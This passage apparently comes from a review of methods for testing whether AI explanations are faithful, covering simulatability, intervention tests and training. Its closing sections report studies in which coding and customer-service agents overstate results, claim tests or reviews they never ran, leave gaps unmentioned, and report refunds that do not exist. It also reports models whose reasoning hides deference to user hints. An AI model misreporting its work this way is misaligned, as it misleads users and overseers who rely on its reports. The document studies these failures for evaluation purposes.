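The researchers also counted the cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The rate was between 5.8% and 15.1% for the ten models they list, and highest for the two smallest. They call these explanations highly misleading, but the count includes cases that the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation. The rate is therefore an upper limit on how often an explanation turned correct predictions into a unanimous error.

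One of these cases is a trolley problem. The car can continue into a barrier and kill its four male passengers (two doctors, an executive and another man), or swerve and kill four women with the same mix of occupations who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. Its explanation was that keeping to the current path is generally preferable to swerving into pedestrians. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch. Both models' choices killed the men each time, and neither explanation mentioned gender.

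Each model answered each version only once, so chance could have affected the answers, particularly in a dilemma with equal numbers on both sides. Still, an observer who believed either explanation would have expected the car to stay on course. The case does not show that hidden social bias causes most misleading explanations. In the income task, misleading explanations were no more common when the counterfactual changed a person's race, sex or age than when it did not.

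### Choosing the counterfactuals

A simulatability score depends heavily on which changed situations the observer is given. If the change is irrelevant to the decision, the agent will do the same thing again, and the observer can predict that without the explanation. If the change is too large, the observer needs information that no short explanation could contain. In an example from Chen and colleagues' paper, a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea, and the observer must then predict whether it will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To do so, the observer has to know the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

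Chen and colleagues told their annotators to fill such gaps with ordinary human knowledge. This keeps the task manageable, but it can penalize a consistent model. For example, a model might believe that omnivores can use chopsticks and wrongly believe that pigs are not omnivores. It would then answer that pigs can't use chopsticks. An annotator who read its explanation and knows that pigs are omnivores would predict the opposite, even though the explanation accurately described the model's belief about omnivores.

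For the six tables, Mayne and colleagues used other real records that differed from the original in at most two features. They made sure each set of neighbouring records included both correct answers, so that the changes were likely to matter. They chose real records because invented ones can be incoherent. When they applied an existing method that changes one feature at a time, it produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. For Qwen 3 32B, the normalized gain fell as they raised the limit on differing features from one to three to five, so scores from studies that use different limits are not comparable.

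Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned over $50,000, and gave her executive job as the main reason. When the record described a Black divorced woman with the same job, the model predicted that she earned no more than that. Its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, so it left out something that affected the prediction. Because both features changed at once, the pair of records can't show which one the explanation should have mentioned.

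### What the observer already knows

An observer who knows the subject well, or who thinks much like the agent, will predict the agent well without an explanation, so the gain from an explanation depends as much on the observer as on the explanation. Among the five predictors, Qwen 3 32B's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9% with explanations and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, which are normalized gains of about 34% and 23%. The comparison is rough, because Gemini's figures rest on about 20,000 predictions and Qwen's on about 122,000, but a stronger predictor seems to benefit less from explanations. A low score with today's best models as observers could therefore mean only that they already predicted the agent well.

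The predictors also often expected the explaining model to change its answer when it gave the same answer to both questions. They made this mistake in 17% to 39% of such cases without the explanation and in 12% to 20% with it. Mayne and colleagues regard this as evidence that explanations correct errors in the observer. It is, but part of the gain may arise because a paragraph arguing for the original answer makes any reader more inclined to predict that answer again, whether or not the argument is the model's real reason. It would help to compare the predictors with one that always expects no change.

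### Does it matter who wrote the explanation?

To test whether any reasonable explanation would help as much, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The normalized gain was lower with the substitute in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Self-explanations produced a higher gain even when the other models were stronger overall.

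In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation put most weight on her having joined within the past two years, whereas Claude's cited her low salary and junior position given her age and education. The counterfactual employee had been there for three to five years and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that this employee would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five observers correctly anticipated each model's new prediction when they read that model's explanation, and got it wrong when they read the other model's.

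Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves. The advantage is real, but it has a simpler interpretation. A model may contain stable assumptions about why employees leave, which shape both its decisions and its explanations. Its explanation of one decision would then help predict others, even if the model could not inspect how it reached that decision.

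Roughly nine-tenths of the normalized gain remained when another model wrote the explanation, so the advantage of self-explanation was small. These other models had each explained their own decision without seeing any behaviour of the model that observers were trying to predict, unlike the external explainers used in search and rescue. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an agent explains itself better than a separate model could after studying many of its actions.

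Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern in questions about Wikipedia passages. After each of three small models answered a question about a passage, GPT-5 mini predicted its answer to a second question about the same passage. Reading Llama 3 8B's step-by-step reasoning for the first question raised the share of exactly correct predictions about that model by 24.0 points. The same reasoning raised the share by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models, so about three-quarters of the benefit came from information that was useful for predicting any of the three.

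Their examples also show that the reasoning can leak the answer to a different question. One follow-up question was about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning already included the fact that the passage does not mention such an office. An observer who reads this can predict that the model will decline to answer, but learns more about the passage than about the model.

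Explanations written after the answer helped much less in this study, with a gain of only 2.8 to 4.5 points. But Chen and colleagues found no clear advantage for reasoning written before the answer, and in Mayne and colleagues' tests, the short explanations Qwen 3 models wrote for users helped more than their long reasoning traces.

### Right about the move, wrong about the reason

The search-and-rescue experiments include a prediction test on an agent that acts over time. After GPT-4 had explained a move, Zhang and colleagues asked it to predict the agent's next action and the reason for it, and scored the two separately. The reason, or *intent*, had to fit the agent's policy to count as correct, so GPT-4 could get the move right and the intent wrong. (Human participants later did a similar task.)

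The table shows the percentage of correct actions and then of correct intents, with 20 cases in each cell.

| Policy and situation | Decision path | Sampled states and actions | No behaviour data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-first, ambiguous | 90 / 95 | 5 / 5 | 30 / 10 |
| Rubble-first, target one step away | 40 / 75 | 75 / 75 | 65 / 65 |
| Fixed pattern | 40 / 25 | 65 / 0 | 35 / 0 |

In the first row, GPT-4 could reliably predict the exploring agents' next move only when it had the decision path. It had also identified their strategy only with that path.

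Given samples of the fixed-pattern agents' behaviour, GPT-4 predicted 65% of their next actions correctly but identified none of their intents. (The paper's text gives the first figure as 60%, but its table gives 65%, or 13 of 20.) GPT-4 noticed from the samples that the agent kept moving north and south, and it could rule out a move further north from the top row, but it did not understand that the agent was following a set route. With so few cases, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 85%, but even a few correct predictions with false reasons are enough to show that GPT-4 can predict an agent's actions without understanding its intent.

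The second row shows the opposite failure. With the decision path, GPT-4 identified the next intent in 75% of cases but the action in only 40%. The researchers attribute this to the path covering only the conditions relevant to the current move. Once that move has achieved the agent's goal, the path contains little information about what comes next, so a correct reason for one action can be of little use for predicting another.

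These figures measure GPT-4's accuracy, but they don't show how much the explanations improved it, because GPT-4 always had one. It could also use the sampled behaviour directly, which is apparently how it got the fixed-pattern moves right. A counterfactual question, such as what the agent would do if the rubble were moved, would be a harder test of the false reasons.

### How far a gain supports a claim of faithfulness

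Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs. Their test relies on the converse, that an explanation which improves prediction is faithful, and this does not follow. Better prediction shows that the explanation gave the observer useful information, or nudged them towards the right prediction, in the situations tested. Hong and Roth acknowledge that an explanation can help in this way and still differ from the process that produced the answer.

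Suppose a model uses age to predict that older employees will stay, but its explanation cites their long service. Age and length of service tend to rise together in real records, so an observer who relies on the explanation will often predict the model's output correctly, even though the explanation names the wrong cause. Realistic counterfactuals make this error harder to detect because they preserve the link between the two. An unusual case, such as a 60-year-old who joined last month, would be a better check because age and length of service would point to different predictions. Evaluators therefore have to trade off how well a test represents normal use against how well it distinguishes between possible causes.

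A gain of zero is just as ambiguous. The explanation may be false, or the observer may have already known everything in it or found it too technical to use.

An operator can rely on the measured improvement in predicting where the engineer will go next, provided that the new situation resembles the ones tested. An auditor who suspects that a model bases its decisions on gender needs a test that changes only gender.

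## Are the stated reasons the ones that changed the action?

An *intervention test* changes the factor that an explanation names, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the agent still takes the same action (π(s′) = π(s), where s′ is the edited state). The test needs no observer, so the result doesn't depend on what a reader knew about the agent. But someone has to translate the explanation into an edit, and the edit may not test exactly what the explanation claims.

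### Splitting an explanation into claims

Kim and colleagues built a system called Faithful Agentic XAI (FAX) that tests its own explanations before a user sees them. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) An LLM receives a question about an agent's action, calls some analysis tools and drafts an answer. One such draft contains the claim mentioned earlier, that an agent in the survival game Crafter made a stone pickaxe to gather iron. The system then checks the draft in four steps:

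1. It splits the draft into claims that are specific enough to test.
2. It records the evidence for each claim. Some claims come from SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a decision and that can be unreliable for complex models. Others come from the LLM's general knowledge of such games. The system also compares the claims with the state, since a resource that the draft calls missing may be in the agent's inventory.
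3. For each doubtful claim, it plans up to three tests that could prove the claim wrong. One tool edits the state and runs the policy. Another searches for a small change to the state that makes the policy act differently.
4. It runs the tests and marks each claim as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive.

A claim is refuted if the action stays the same, corroborated if the action changes as predicted, and inconclusive if the edit is invalid or the result is ambiguous. The LLM then rewrites the answer. It keeps corroborated claims, removes or corrects refuted ones, and omits inconclusive ones or states them cautiously.

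Removing the iron tests whether iron in the current state triggered the action, but not whether the agent made the pickaxe for later use. A player in Crafter needs a stone pickaxe to mine iron, so an agent might make one to mine iron it has not found yet. In that case, removing the iron it can see would not change the action, and the test would wrongly reject a correct explanation of what the pickaxe is for. To test this longer-term purpose, researchers would have to let the agent play on and see whether it looks for iron.

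A corroborated claim can also be unhelpful. Making the pickaxe takes wood, so an agent with no wood would probably do something else. That would corroborate the claim that the agent made the pickaxe because it had wood, which is true but hardly explains the choice. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that finding a change that alters the action does not prove that the action had only one cause.

### Three agents with different aims

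To test the system, the researchers trained three policies in Crafter with different rewards. The Diamond Seeker gets extra reward for progress towards diamonds, the Item Hoarder for a full inventory, and the Pacifist loses reward when it attacks monsters. Two policies can choose the same action for different reasons. The benchmark has 40 scenarios, each with a policy, a game state and a question such as "When will the model sleep?"

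The language model Qwen3-32B, acting as evaluator, derives five tests from each explanation. Each test consists of a claim, an edit to the state and the action that the agent should take if the claim is right. *Faithfulness* here is the share of tests in which the policy takes the predicted action. The researchers repeated the evaluation with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Language models also scored relevance and fluency.

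| Method | Faithfulness (32B evaluator) | Faithfulness (8B evaluator) | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model, no tools | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Tool outputs shown directly | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Language model using tools freely | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Same workflow as FAX, no verification | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

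The plain language model had no information about the particular agent, yet its explanations were almost perfect for relevance and fluency. Access to the tools barely improved faithfulness. Only the verification step improved it substantially, and that step raised the average number of tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) used per answer from 3,881 to 6,129. Even with verification, more than half of the predictions were wrong.

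The sample is small. The 40 scenarios reuse ten questions and 14 game states, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Even in the worst case, where the five predictions from a scenario are always all right or all wrong and each method has in effect only 40 results, the gap between 0.46 and 0.20 would be about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real. Under the same assumption, the smaller evaluator's gap between 0.28 and 0.17 would be only slightly more than one standard error. Each type of question has only ten scenarios, so differences between types, such as FAX's 0.54 on "why" questions and 0.35 on questions about when the agent would do something, mean little.

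Using a language model as the predictor causes further problems. The two evaluators' scores agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.46, and one of the evaluators, Qwen3-32B, had also written the explanations. The normalized simulatability gain would require predictions made without an explanation. The evaluators made none, so the plain language model's 0.14 is the nearest thing to a baseline.

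The evaluator also derives its tests from each explanation separately, so the methods are not compared on the same tests. An explanation from FAX may include what the agent did after a particular edit, and the evaluator's printed instructions do not exclude that edit from the tests. Some correct predictions may therefore repeat a result already in the explanation. Testing every method on a fixed set of edits, chosen before anyone saw the explanations, would be fairer.

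### Knowing the task without knowing the model

Kim and colleagues also tested the methods on three standard datasets, used to predict whether a patient has diabetes, whether a defendant will reoffend and whether a borrower is a good credit risk. The models being explained make yes-or-no predictions, so random guessing would score 0.50. The plain language model had no access to the models it was explaining, yet it had the highest average faithfulness, at 0.74, compared with 0.70 for FAX. It could assume that those models had learned the usual patterns, such as a link between high blood sugar and diabetes.

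To separate knowledge of the task from knowledge of the model, the researchers removed the feature that best fitted common assumptions about each task and retrained the models without it. The plain language model's average fell to 0.60, while FAX scored 0.71. On the reoffending task, the plain language model dropped from 0.78 to 0.44, which is worse than guessing. But on the diabetes task it rose from 0.71 to 0.79, perhaps because the remaining features still followed familiar medical patterns. Removing one feature therefore only partly separates the two kinds of knowledge. A stronger test would train a model to use a feature in an unexpected direction, as the explore-first engineer does when it ignores rubble.

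### Influence and mention

FAX checks the reasons an explanation gives, so it can miss a factor the explanation leaves out. To catch such an omission, an auditor has to change the factor, see whether the decision changes, and then look for the factor in the explanation.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) did this by inserting random adjectives and adverbs into questions. In one question, the text describes an older man sweeping the ground and someone else entering a building, and the model Qwen2.5-72B has to decide whether it follows that the man is outdoors. The model gave 99.8% probability to the answer that the text leaves this open. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it gave 93.8% to the answer that he is outdoors. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, with no mention of "greyish",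 the word that had changed its answer.

The simplest score is the share of influential insertions that the explanations mention. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question in every explanation. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, argued that a useful explanation must also leave out factors that had no effect. It therefore measured the correlation between how much an insertion changed the model's probabilities and whether the explanation mentioned it.

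Siegel and colleagues simplified this to the *phi-Correlational Counterfactual Test* (Phi-CCT), which needs no probabilities. For each edit, I is 1 if the decision changed and 0 otherwise, and M is 1 if the explanation mentions the edit and 0 otherwise. Phi-CCT is the correlation between I and M over all the edits. It is 1 if the explanations mention exactly the edits that changed the decision, and 0 if whether an edit is mentioned is unrelated to whether it changed the decision.

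Suppose researchers make 100 edits with these results:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the decision | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Did not change the decision | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

For a table like this, the correlation is

φ = (15 × 50 − 5 × 30) / √(20 × 80 × 45 × 55) = 600 / 1,990 ≈ 0.30

The explanations mention 75% of the edits that mattered, but also 37.5% of those that did not. Explanations that mentioned everything would catch every edit that mattered, but the first row would be 20 and 0 and the second 80 and 0, making the top of the fraction 20 × 0 − 0 × 80 = 0. The bottom would also be zero, because a correlation is undefined when one quantity never varies, and researchers count this case as a score of zero. Mentioning 95% of the edits at random does no better, because 19 × 4 − 1 × 76 is also zero. Siegel and colleagues proved that if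 mentions are statistically independent of influence, the expected score can't exceed zero.

The score depends on how often edits change the decision. If only 2% of the edits in the example had done so, the same mention rates of 75% and 37.5% would give a correlation of about 0.11. In one of Siegel and colleagues' datasets, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's decision. When influential edits are this rare, it is mostly unnecessary mentions that lower the correlation, so short explanations score better. The researchers proposed a second measure that asks for explanations of different lengths and compares the two mention rates directly. Across 75 models, those that did better on the tasks also tended to give more faithful explanations on all the researchers' measures. But the tasks were common-sense questions, which give a good model little incentive to hide how it decided.

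An explanation can also mention the inserted word without giving it as a reason. A program searches the explanation for the word, so an explanation that says the word made no difference would still count as mentioning it.

### Training models to mention what mattered

Once a measure can be computed automatically, developers can train on it. In July 2026, Cheah and colleagues published experiments that trained the small models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B this way. Each explanation received a reward of 1 if it mentioned an edit that had changed the decision or left out one that had not, and 0 otherwise. The edits were either random words or opinions in favour of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The researchers balanced the data so that half the edits had changed the decision, so a model that always or never mentioned the edit would be rewarded only half the time.

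The table gives Phi-CCT before and after training. The familiar datasets were used in training, but with different questions, and the new datasets were not used in training.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Familiar datasets | New datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Random words | Random words | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Qwen | Random words | Random words | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
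| Llama | Opinions | Opinions | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Qwen | Opinions | Opinions | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |
| Llama | Random words | Opinions | 0.04 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.04 |
| Qwen | Random words | Opinions | 0.06 → 0.07 | 0.05 → 0.14 |
| Llama | Opinions | Random words | 0.05 → 0.18 | −0.07 → 0.11 |
| Qwen | Opinions | Random words | 0.21 → 0.21 | 0.07 → 0.12 |

Training clearly worked on the kind of edit the models had practised with. The gains from training on opinions carried over to new datasets, especially in Qwen, but the gains from random words hardly did, although the paper describes generalization across datasets as consistent. Little carried over from one kind of edit to the other. The main exception is Llama's rise to 0.18, which the paper reports inconsistently. In the text, the model was trained on random words and tested on opinions, and the paper suggests that models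 may learn a more abstract rule from random words. The results table reverses the two, which would leave that suggestion without support.

Other features of the experiment make the gains look larger than they might be in practice. Before training, the researchers labelled which edits affected the model's decisions, and they did not update the labels even though training could change those decisions. They warn that part of the gain may come from decisions shifting to fit the old labels. The scores also come from balanced data. If a model made both kinds of error equally often, a score of 0.66 there would correspond to about 0.20 on data where only 1.4% of edits had an effect.

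One of the printed examples shows how much the score depends on wording. Inserting "smilingly" into a sentence about a model doing a photo shoot changed Qwen's answer. Before training, Qwen explained that the sentence "introduces the idea of smiling", which was not in the original description. The program counted this as no mention of the inserted word. After training on opinions, Qwen gave nearly the same explanation but used the word "smilingly", and it received the reward. The two explanations are about equally informative, so in this case training raised the score without improving the explanation.

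Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models when their written reasoning helped another model predict their answers to changed questions. Some changes removed a hint, such as a user's opinion or a leaked answer key. When the reasoning didn't help, the model rewrote it to state what had influenced the answer. On one dataset, the share of influential hints that a monitor could detect from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a spouse's last donut and adds that they think it wasn't. The trained model first argues that it was wrong and then writes, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective," so a reader can see that it still defers to the user.

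When the changed questions were more varied, such as asking for the least instead of the most, prediction improved by only about 2 percentage points. The researchers trained on hints and varied questions separately and found that neither helped with the other. Training on hints in favour of an answer also helped little with hints against one. On a 100-point scale that combines detection and false alarms, Qwen3-235B rose from 34 to 72 on hints in favour but only from 53 to 57 on hints against. These results suggest that models learn to disclose particular kinds of influence, and that developers would need to train on each kind they care about.

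Training models to explain their decisions faithfully sometimes carries over better to other kinds of explanation than to new tasks. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) trained models to name the one word that mattered most to their decision, and counted an answer as faithful if blacking out that word changed the decision. The trained models also got better at rewriting a sentence so that their own decision would change, though they had not been trained to do so. The gains on new tasks were smaller, at 4 to 7 percentage points for the larger of the two models.

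All these tests use questions with short answers. None of the trained models had to explain a sequence of actions in an environment, so it is an open question whether an agent trained this way would disclose why it deleted a file.

### Changing the reason itself

LLM agents often write down their reasoning before they act, so researchers can edit that reasoning to test whether it affects the outcome. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a method that replaces one reasoning step with one that contradicts it, lets the agent continue, and compares the final answers. If the answer never changes, the original step probably had little effect on it.

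*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) reports a test of this type on 400 pairs of actions from ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The researchers inserted a plausible but wrong reason for choosing the worse action. The original model followed it 81.75% of the time, but only 28.25% of the time after training to judge which of two actions is better.

This improves the agent, but what it means for faithfulness is less clear. The original model's actions depended heavily on the written reason, which is what this kind of test measures. The trained model may have been checking the reason against the situation, or ignoring it. Siegel and colleagues therefore distinguish whether a decision depends on the written reasoning from whether an explanation reflects how the model decided. An explanation written after the action can't have caused it but may still be accurate.

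### Backup causes and joint causes

Doi and colleagues blacked out each word in turn to find the one that mattered most to the smaller model's decision. Blacking out that word changed the decision in only 34% of the examples they checked, so no one-word explanation could have done much better on those examples. In a sentence like "I hate this awful weather", either "hate" or "awful" is enough to make the tone negative, so removing one leaves the tone negative. Results from changing one factor at a time would therefore suggest that neither word mattered.

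*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan and is rejected. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her score and rejected her anyway. If her credit had been good, the bank would still have rejected her without looking. Neither change alters the outcome, yet the reason for her rejection was clearly her gender. The remedy is to hold fixed the fact that Alice did not fail a credit check, since she never had one. With that fact fixed, she would have got the loan if she had been a man.

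Deleting the rubble is also a poor test of why the engineer moved east, because a backup cause could produce the same move. If a rubble-first engineer explores when it has no rubble to clear, and any other unexplored rooms are far away to the south-west, it could still move east after the rubble is deleted.

| What lies to the east | Rubble-first engineer | Explore-first engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Rubble and an unexplored room | Goes east | Goes east |
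| Unexplored room only | Goes east | Goes east |
| Rubble only | Goes east | Goes elsewhere |
| Neither | Goes elsewhere | Goes elsewhere |

Removing only the rubble doesn't change the rubble-first engineer's move, which is east either way (first two rows). Removing the rubble does change its move if the researchers first mark the room as explored (last two rows). Two factors give four combinations, but ten give 1,024. Urbaniak and colleagues sample combinations and average the results instead of trying them all, which risks missing a cause that shows up in only a few combinations.

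Joint causes lead to a different mistake, that of accepting an incomplete explanation as complete. If an agent retreats only when it is both injured and near a monster, removing either factor changes the action. An explanation that mentions only the injury would therefore pass the test, although injury alone does not make the agent retreat.

### Edited states and learned causal models

Each additional edit also makes the resulting state less likely to be one the agent would ever meet. A neural network may behave erratically in a situation unlike any in its training, and that behaviour reveals little about its normal reasons. *RACCER* (2023), a method for finding changed states in which an agent would act differently, criticizes earlier methods for judging such states mainly by their similarity to the original. Similarity is a poor guide in a game, because two states can differ by one number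 even when no sequence of moves leads from one to the other. *RACCER* looks for states that the agent could reach. Kim and colleagues would mark a test on an impossible state as inconclusive, but someone must first notice that the state is impossible.

Urbaniak and colleagues' approach also requires a causal model of whatever is being explained. For the bank, this is a short list of rules. For a trained agent, researchers usually have to learn the model from data. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) proposed learning a causal model and using it to explain why an agent chose one action over another. Such an explanation might be that the agent built a barracks because barracks produce soldiers and soldiers help to win.

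In *Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions!*, an information-systems conference paper, Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan (2026) tested several kinds of explanation for reinforcement-learning agents, both with people and with functional tests that involve no users. The functional tests revealed problems with the faithfulness of the causal explanations. Such problems can arise when a causal model describes the game correctly but not the agent. For example, barracks produce soldiers, but the agent may have built a barracks only because it always does so at that point in the game. Researchers could check by changing the number of soldiers the agent already has and rerunning the policy.

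## Do language-model agents report truthfully on their own actions?

A language-model agent that uses tools may take hundreds of steps before it tells the user what it did and why. Evaluators need to test these two parts of its account separately. The software that runs the agent normally records every tool call in an *action log*, which an evaluator can compare with the agent's account of its actions. But the log doesn't record the agent's reasons. If an agent deletes a file and says the file was a duplicate, the log can confirm the deletion, and perhaps that the agent had compared the two files, but not that the agent deleted the file because it was a duplicate.

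### Comparing a report with the log

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a program that misreads dates. The agent finishes with this message:

> I corrected the date parser and ran the full test suite, and all the tests pass. I changed the parser rather than the import script because other programs depend on it.

The log of this invented session contains three tool calls. The agent opened the parser, opened the test file and edited the parser. An evaluator would then:

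1. Collect the complete log, including calls by any subagents (agents to which the first one delegated work).
2. Split the message into claims that can be checked one at a time.
3. Decide what log entry would support each claim. For the test run, this is a command that starts the tests.
4. Look for that entry, and check that it concerns the same files and the same version of the code.
5. Label each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved.

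| Claim | What the log shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edited the parser | An edit to the parser | Supported |
| The edit corrected the fault | Nothing ran after the edit | Unresolved |
| The agent ran the full test suite | No such call | Contradicted |
| All the tests pass | No test output | Unresolved, but the agent had no basis for saying so |
| It chose the parser because other programs depend on it | It never opened another program | The log can't settle this |

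The fourth step causes most of the difficulty. If the agent had run the tests and then edited the parser again, the log would contain a test run, but of an older version. In a similar case from *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of agents that build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output, but the final file differed from every version it had run.

If an agent claims an action that is missing from its log, this proves the claim false only if the log is complete. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, notes that tool calls and edits may take place outside the chat logs. A false claim also doesn't show that the agent intended to deceive. *MCAIR* (2026) defines a completion report as unfaithful if it implies success that the log does not support, regardless of the agent's intent.

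### Invented actions and overstated results

In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce published an investigation of truthfulness in a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* as evidence that agents claim actions they never took. They add that OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

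In recent coding work, few of agents' misleading reports seem to involve wholly invented actions. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, classified 339 claims from real sessions in which a user had challenged the agent and the agent had admitted the problem. Only 13 (3.8%) misreported the agent's actions, while 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. Other claims credited real results to the wrong thing. In one session, the agent pushed a fix and announced that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had run on the previous version. Because users noticed all of these errors, the sample probably underrepresents errors that are hard for users to spot.

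Yang and colleagues annotated 435 other reports and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37%), counting claims that went beyond the evidence as well as false ones. The share of individual claims that are unfaithful is lower, because a typical report makes several claims. The paper does not give this share for the 2,356 claims used to test an automatic detector, but the detector's published error rates imply that it was about one in five.

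Some of the claims were about causes. For example, one agent told its user that a particular audio component produced a silent stream, although nothing it had observed isolated that component as the cause. This claim is about why a program failed, not why the agent acted as it did, and further tests could settle it.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents over 504 steps. In all 288 steps with readable tool calls, the agent ran the test suite before its final message. The study still confirmed 13 over-claims. In one, the agent said that its one test passed, but its code failed all three of the study's hidden tests. An evaluator who checked only whether the tests had run would have missed this over-claim.

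Admissions of failure may be more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE*, all nine unsupported reports by the agents doing the building claimed completion, while none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the log. With only 21 such reports, the true error rate for admissions could be as high as about 16%.

### Claiming to have read every file

Smyth and colleagues designed a test that depends very little on judging the quality of the work. They gave 12 models five review tasks, such as a security audit and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. A file counted as touched if the agent or a subagent saw at least one line that appeared in no other file. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each agent's report with the list of files that agent had left untouched.

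Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs the report was misleading, either because it claimed a complete review or because it did not mention the gap. These two kinds of misleading report were distributed very differently across models:

| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed a complete review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
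| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| All 12 models | 774 | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

Grok-4.6 looks far more honest than Claude Opus 5 if only explicit false claims count. If omissions also count, Opus 5 does better, with 59% of its incomplete runs misleading, compared with 76% for Grok. Omissions are harder to judge, however. For example, an agent might search every file for a keyword and leave the files without a match untouched. A report that didn't mention this would hardly be dishonest.

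The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

These rates come from five tasks built to be demanding, so they don't measure how often agents overclaim in everyday use. Smyth and colleagues used large sets of files with evidence spread across them, partly because simpler sets did not reliably produce overclaiming.

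### A rate of what?

An evaluator can check whether the claimed result exists instead of reading the log. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, did this with simulated customer-service tasks. For example, an agent might say it has issued a refund when the database has no record of one. Of 9,876 runs by eight models, 1,730 failed, and the agent claimed success in 616 of those, or 36% of failures and 6% of all runs. A company deciding whether to use the agent may care more about the 6%, but the 36% is the relevant rate for a customer whose refund never arrived.

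Agents reported 45% of their failures as successes on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but 3% on telecom tasks, where a simulated user could check the result independently. Advani suggests that independent checking may deter false claims, but says more environments of this kind are needed to establish the cause.

Developers now publish their own figures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates, from simulated ChatGPT conversations, that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresents completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. It also describes a case where Sol updated a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, the three GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. These findings are compatible because the 30% is a relative change across ordinary conversations, while the 93.6% is a rate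 among long, incomplete reviews.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as the newer Astra and, when the search tool was unavailable, failed to say so ten times as often. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, so neither model's rate applies to normal use. The ratios also don't show how often either model misreported, since a fourfold difference could mean 40% against 10% or 0.4% against 0.1%. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models also score "false completion claims".

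Comparing reports with long logs by hand is slow, and language models have had mixed success at it. None of the older models that Advani tried as judges of the customer-service runs did much better than chance, partly because confident closing messages misled them. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them. With a procedure based on their classification of errors, it caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Some of the remaining disagreements between the detector and the annotators concerned what counts as evidence. For example, one agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The annotators accepted this because the command normally does so, but the detector flagged it because the agent had never checked that the file existed.

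### Changing how the agent is asked

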